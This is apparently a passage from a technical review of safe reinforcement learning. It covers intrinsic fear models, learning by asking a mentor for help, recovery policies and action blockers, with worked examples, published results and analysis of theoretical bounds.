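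They proved that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help in a constant share of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm for agents that can apply what they learn to similar situations, provided the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approaches zero, and so does its shortfall compared with the mentor. A second paper from 2025, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends this approach to Markov decision processes, where an action can also affect which states the agent reaches later.

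These guarantees assume that the agent keeps what the mentor has taught it, but a neural network might forget it as the agent asks for help less often. A designer could store the mentor's answers permanently and keep training on them, which would preserve examples of the safe action in dangerous situations. If the mentor avoids every trap, though, those answers would include no examples of what happens inside one.

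## Learned warnings: intrinsic fear and its successors

Intrinsic fear, which Lipton and colleagues proposed as a remedy for perpetual catastrophe, stores examples of danger rather than a mentor's answers about what to do near it. A second network, the fear model, learns to recognise states from which the agent may soon reach a catastrophe, and the program lowers the agent's reward for entering them. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a parent scolding a child for running around with a knife, so that the child can learn to stop without stabbing anyone.

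### The algorithm

The agent is an ordinary DQN with a replay buffer and epsilon-greedy exploration. The program adds a catastrophe detector, which outputs 1 for a catastrophe state and 0 for any other state, and the fear model, a network of the same design as the DQN that outputs a single number between 0 and 1. It also keeps two permanent lists of states, one of dangerous states and one of safe ones. Training then repeats four steps:

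1. The agent acts, and the program stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. If the agent has reached a catastrophe, the program adds the last few states before it to the danger list and the earlier states of the episode to the safe list. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. If the episode was shorter than the radius, all its states go on the danger list.
3. The program trains the Q-network on a batch from the replay buffer, using a changed target.
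4. The program trains the fear model on a separate batch. Half of this batch comes from the danger list, with the label 1, and half from the safe list, with the label 0.

For a transition from s to s′, the Q-network's new target is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

F(s′) is the fear model's score for the new state, and the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty for a high score. If the new state is a catastrophe that ends the episode, the target is r − λ.

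In the first section's crossing example, driving on had a target of 8.2 and braking had a value of 4.5. Suppose λ is 10 and the fear model's score for the state after driving on is 0.4. The resulting penalty of 4 lowers the target to 4.2. If the score for the state after braking is zero, further updates will make braking the greedy action without a collision.

The fear factor starts at 0 and rises steadily to its full value, which takes a million steps in Cart-Pole. Lipton and colleagues found that this made training more stable. One likely reason is that a new fear model has seen few deaths, so its early scores are close to arbitrary.

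The published description leaves some details uncertain. The printed target has no discount factor, although the paper includes one in the target for an ordinary DQN. The omission is probably a misprint, because without discounting, an agent that never died in Adventure Seeker would have an infinite return. The March 2017 pseudocode gradually phases in only the penalty at death, whereas the text describes phasing in the whole fear factor. In the text, the agent adds safe states to their list after a catastrophe, so it would add no more if it stopped dying, but in the pseudocode it adds them on every step without a catastrophe.

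### Why the fear model can remember what the Q-network forgets

Suppose an agent dies 14 times with a fear radius of five, which puts about 70 states on the danger list. With batches of 32, the fear model trains on 16 of these states at every update, so over a million updates it trains on each one about 230,000 times. An ordinary replay buffer of a million transitions would discard all 14 deaths after a million safe steps.

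The fear model's labels also stay at 0 and 1, whereas the Q-network's targets move whenever its own estimates change. The two networks share no weights, so the Q-network can learn a better route through the rest of the task without changing the fear model's scores. But Lipton and colleagues say their method works only as long as the fear model doesn't itself suffer from catastrophic forgetting.

Because the fear model trains on equal numbers of danger and safe states, its scores are no longer true probabilities. Suppose the danger list has 5,000 states and the safe list has 995,000. The agent has visited one kind of state 1,000 times and died soon afterwards on 10 of those visits, so the real risk is 1%. Those 10 visits make up 0.2% of the danger list, and the other 990 make up about 0.1% of the safe list. A fear model that fitted its batches perfectly would give the state a score of about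 0.67.

If the agent then spent nine million safe steps elsewhere and the program added them all to the safe list, the score would rise to 0.95, although the agent had learned nothing new about that state. Long periods of safety therefore raise the fear model's score for dangerous states the agent no longer visits, the opposite of what can happen with a Q-network. This helps prevent relapses but could keep the agent away from states it would now handle well.

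The Q-network can still forget, because it learns about fear penalties only from transitions in its replay buffer. If the agent stays well away from danger, the buffer will eventually contain no fear penalties, and the value of approaching the danger can drift upwards as before. But the agent then receives a penalty some distance before the catastrophe. If it relearns quickly enough, the cycle of forgetting and relearning continues without any deaths.

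In Adventure Seeker, a player that always moves right crosses the last 0.05 of the hill in about five steps, which may not be long enough for this. If the agent trains on batches of 32 from a buffer of a million transitions, it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing any of those new transitions before it falls. An agent that learned from each step as it happened would at least make five updates before falling.

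Fear should work better if the agent's policy changes gradually. An agent whose threshold moves slowly up the hill spends a long time at the border of the danger zone, repeatedly entering, losing points and turning back. Those visits give it new evidence for moving left without any falls. The fear penalty also changes the reward slope that made Adventure Seeker dangerous, because the reward now drops before the edge. With a fear factor of 40, a rise of only 0.00025 in the fear score cancels the gain from climbing another hundredth of the hill.

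### How far ahead the warning has to come

In Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short fear radius, apparently of five steps. Some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave nonzero scores only for the last five steps before a failure, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. A step in the standard version of Cart-Pole lasts 0.02 seconds, so the warning came a tenth of a second before the failure.

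By then the agent is in a dead end. The penalties still lower the value of the move that led there, but the agent incurs them only by failing, so it can't use them to practise a recovery. In the better runs, the fear model's scores were often between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these intermediate scores helped by letting the agent distinguish mildly dangerous states from hopeless ones.

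They settled on a radius of 20, or 0.4 seconds, and found that for many problems the best radius was wider than prior knowledge would suggest. But a wider radius also labels more harmless states as dangerous. In Adventure Seeker, a radius of 20 would start the danger zone at around 0.8, and an agent that stayed below it would lose about 16% of its reward.

No radius would work well on the narrow bridges from the previous section, because every square is one step from a fall. A fear model could mark the whole bridge as dangerous, and the agent might refuse to cross. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that their method might fail where a single action from any state can cause a catastrophe. They expect most real environments to be safer than this, since a car can't hit anyone in the next second if nobody is nearby.

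### Results on the toy problems and Atari games

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs of the game, whereas the ordinary DQNs kept falling throughout training. Lipton and colleagues call the agents with intrinsic fear immortal. Any player on that hill can still fall, but one that turns back at 0.9 almost never does. This comparison is the best evidence that intrinsic fear remedies perpetual catastrophe, because the same kind of agent relapsed without it.

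The Atari results are harder to interpret. Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of only 0.5 on Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. In Seaquest, fear raised the score without reducing the overall rate of lost lives. The agents seemed to lose fewer lives early in training and more later, once they had found a way to score higher.

The small fear factor might explain why the deaths didn't fall. Even if the fear model gave a score of 1 to each of the five states before a death, the agent would lose 3 points in total, 2.5 for fear and 0.5 for dying. If the program clipped game rewards to 1, as the original DQN did, four extra hits would outweigh that loss.

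The agents with fear also outperformed the DQNs in Asteroids, by a larger margin than in Seaquest. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the DQN earned no reward in the few thousand episodes of training, while the agent with fear learned to score. Because the DQN never learned to play Freeway, it had no skill to forget, so this result is evidence that fear can speed up learning, but not that it prevents relapses.

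### Fear or a plain penalty

Intrinsic fear penalises the agent for approaching a catastrophe and also subtracts λ from the reward when the agent dies. The ordinary DQN in Adventure Seeker gets neither penalty, so comparing the two agents can't show which penalty stopped the deaths.

The obvious control is a DQN with no fear model that receives a penalty of λ at death. The 2018 version of Lipton and colleagues' paper contains no such test, and the results plotted in the March 2017 version compare intrinsic fear only with DQN and expected SARSA.

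I doubt that the penalty at death explains the result in Adventure Seeker. With a fear factor of 40, a fall from 0.95 would add a 40-point penalty to the roughly 95 points the agent already loses in future rewards. Even a penalty of 1,000 lowers the best threshold only from 0.95 to 0.94. At position 0.99, a 40-point penalty would widen the gap in value between turning back and going on, from about 47 to 66, which might delay a relapse. But the penalty would still disappear from the data once the agent stopped falling, whereas the fear model keeps its examples.

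Two more controls would test this explanation. One would give the agent a fixed, hand-written penalty for every position above 0.9, providing an early warning that could not be lost through further training. If this agent did as well as one with intrinsic fear, the early penalty would be enough, and the fear model's main contribution would be finding the danger zone automatically. The other would train the fear model only on recent states. If the falls returned, that would be good evidence that the permanent lists matter.

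### What the theorems guarantee

The March 2017 version of the paper includes a theorem that intrinsic fear leaves the best policy unchanged if that policy never enters the danger zone and the fear model gives a score of exactly zero everywhere outside it. Under these conditions, the best policy incurs no penalty, and the penalty can only lower the return of policies that enter the zone. But a classifier with the usual kind of output never gives a score of exactly zero, and many good policies pass near danger.

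In the 2018 version, Lipton and colleagues allow the best policy to visit the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, which here has nothing to do with random exploration. They measure a policy π by its average reward per step, η(π), with rewards between 0 and 1. Let η_F(π) be the average after subtracting the fear penalties, π* the best policy for the original reward and π_F the best policy for the changed one. The argument then runs

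η(π_F) ≥ η_F(π_F) ≥ η_F(π*) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The first inequality holds because the fear penalty never increases the reward, and the second because π_F is the best policy under the changed reward. The third holds because the penalty lowers π*'s reward by at most λ on at most a fraction ε of its steps, provided that the fear model still outputs zero outside the danger zone. So the agent loses at most λε in average reward by optimising the changed reward.

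With a fear factor of 40, this bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025, because it then allows a loss of 1, and no policy can lose more than that anyway. The bound is even looser for Adventure Seeker. With a radius of five, the danger zone starts at about 0.95, which is also where the best policy tends to stay. That policy would spend about half its time in the zone, so the bound would allow a loss of about 20 points per step in a game where the reward never exceeds 1.

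The second theorem allows for errors in the learned fear model. Its bound contains the term

3200 (VC + log(1/δ)) / N

N is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension measures a classifier's flexibility as the largest number of points it could label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 100, a million examples and δ at 0.05, the term is about 0.33. The bound multiplies this term by the fear factor λ, which gives about 13 when λ is 40. Reducing the product to 0.1 would take about 130 million examples.

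Real fear models are probably far more flexible than this. A neural network's VC dimension usually grows at least in line with its number of weights, and a standard Atari DQN has more than a million. Such bounds also assume independent examples from a fixed source, whereas an agent's successive states are related and change with its policy. The result therefore gives little assurance that a fear model will work, but it doesn't imply that one will fail, because classifiers often do much better than such worst-case bounds suggest.

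Neither theorem gives an upper bound on the number of catastrophes. Like the earlier results on penalties, both describe only the best policy, which a DQN may not find or keep.

Even small false alarms can do serious harm when the fear factor λ is large. Suppose an agent in Adventure Seeker is at 0.9, λ is 40, γ is 0.99 and the fear model gives every safe state a score of 0.1. The agent earns 0.9 points per step but loses 4 to the fear penalty, so staying alive forever is worth about −310. Walking through the danger zone and over the edge is worth about −240, because the penalties stop when the agent dies, so the agent does better by jumping. The agents in the experiment stopped dying, so their fear models must have kept false alarms low enough to avoid this.

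### Fear from other people's examples

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. They wanted an agent to fear death without experiencing it first, much as a child learns to fear a hot stove from a parent's warning. They tested the agent in Sidewalk, a simulated task in which it has a first-person view and must walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode with no penalty.

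The experimenters made 38 short sequences in which an agent takes three actions towards the road and 38 in which it moves some other way. They trained a network with an external memory to tell the two kinds apart. While the agent learned the task with PPO, the network compared the agent's last three views with the stored examples and imposed a penalty if the match exceeded a threshold. An earlier version used single images instead of sequences.

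| Agent | Average episode length, in steps | Average fear penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear from single images | 61 | 29.6 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 6.2 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 3.6 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 9.5 |

The single-image version penalised the agent constantly, by about half a point per step on average. Sanchez and colleagues explain that this effectively punished the agent for staying alive, so its best option was to end the episode.

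With sequences and a low or middle threshold, the agent lasted 14 to 20 steps longer than it did without fear, a modest gain given that the results varied by about 8 to 11 steps. With the highest threshold, episodes were shorter than without fear, which the researchers attributed to riskier behaviour. None of the agents learned the task. The best averaged 0.001 points, compared with 0.769 for a method that starts from a known optimal policy. Episodes stop after 150 steps, so an agent could get a good survival figure by staying on the pavement.

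The examples in this method stay in the data after the agent becomes safe, and the agent doesn't have to die to provide them. But Sanchez and colleagues report averages over 1,000 episodes and don't say whether an agent that had learned to avoid the road later went back to it. The method also can't warn the agent about a danger missing from the examples.

McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Visceral Machines*, had already trained an intrinsic reward on human pulse measurements, which change with the nervous system's fight-or-flight response. People tend to get nervous near a cliff edge or on a fast bend, so this signal can provide a warning well before any accident. It is presumably less useful for dangers that people don't notice.

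### Recovery policies

A fear model can overestimate the danger of a state, because some of its training examples come from visits before the agent became skilled. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* avoids this by estimating the risk for an agent that does its best to escape. The paper compares its method to giving a beginner driver an expert who can take over at the last moment.

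The expert is a second policy that tries only to avoid failure. Before the main agent starts learning, the program trains this recovery policy and a network that estimates risk, using two million recorded transitions. Half come from training an ordinary SAC agent and half from random actions, which the experimenters added because the SAC agent's failures were too similar to one another.

During training, the main agent proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk is below a threshold, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the recovery policy acts. In both cases, the program records the outcome under the action that the main agent proposed. Dangerous proposals are therefore recorded as leading to a detour and a low reward, so the main agent can learn to stop making them without having to fail first.

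The experimenters freeze the risk network and the recovery policy at this point to keep training stable, which also prevents either from forgetting what it learned. If the main agent's value estimates drift and it proposes a fatal action again, the recovery policy should still step in.

They tested the method on five simulated navigation tasks in which any contact with an unsafe area ended the episode. The table gives the number of failures during training and, for the new method, the share of 500 test episodes that ended in failure.

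| Task | Failures in training, SAC | Failures in training, RRL | Failures in training, new method | Test failures, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 | 311 | 119 | 2.3% |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 | 92 | 86 | 1.8% |
| PointGoal1 | 12,375 | 408 | 236 | 3.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 | 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 | 546 | 706 | 4.8% |

The new method had fewer training failures than RRL, the earlier recovery method, in every task except DoggoGoal1, where the agent controls a four-legged robot. It also interfered less. In PointGoal1, it earned about 14 points per episode, compared with 1.2 for RRL and 12.6 for SAC, but in DoggoGoal1 it earned only 7, compared with 17 for SAC.

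These counts exclude the failures an agent made while the recorded data was being collected. The paper proves that the method keeps an agent out of dead-ends, assuming a deterministic environment and exact risk estimates. The trained network fell short of this guarantee, with a failure rate of 2% to 9%.

In the test most relevant to perpetual catastrophe, the experimenters added a trained recovery policy to SAC agents that had learned without any protection. In PointGoal1, the share of failed episodes fell from 75% to zero, and the reward dropped from 12.6 to 10.6. In CarGoal1, failures fell from 73% to 2.8%, but the reward halved. The recovery policy took over on about 30% of steps in these two tasks. It can evidently protect an agent that has not learned to avoid danger, so it should also be able to protect one that has forgotten how.

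The risk network doesn't need a fear radius because it learns a value function that carries the risk of failure back to earlier states. In their sepsis study, Fatemi and colleagues argue similarly for value functions, because their values have a guaranteed link to what could still happen under the best treatment, while a classifier trained on immediate outcomes does not. They use a second network, trained to estimate whether recovery is still reachable, to confirm the first network's alarms.

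In the sepsis study's hospital records, the combined warnings detected serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervened. They also classified 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died as having reduced the chances of survival. But value functions depend on their own estimates for later states, so errors can spread from one state to another. A fear model avoids this because its labels are fixed. Both the sepsis study and the recovery method used fixed training data, so safe behaviour could not displace the examples of failure.

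Ju, Peters and Arenz's safety system for a four-legged robot combines features of both approaches. Its short-range predictor keeps learning, like a fear model, but the system uses the predictions to change the robot's actions and not just its rewards. The robot therefore doesn't have to relearn its values before a warning takes effect.

### Blocking the action

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues also change the agent's actions directly, using the classifier (the "blocker") that replaced the human overseer in the Pong experiment.

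With the blocker in place, the agent caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Pong, the agent still kept attempting them, so the blocker prevented the harm caused by forgetting but did not stop the forgetting. In Road Runner, where moves that lead to a death are harder to recognise, the blocker reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them. A blocker of this kind is likely to fail in situations unlike those in its training data.
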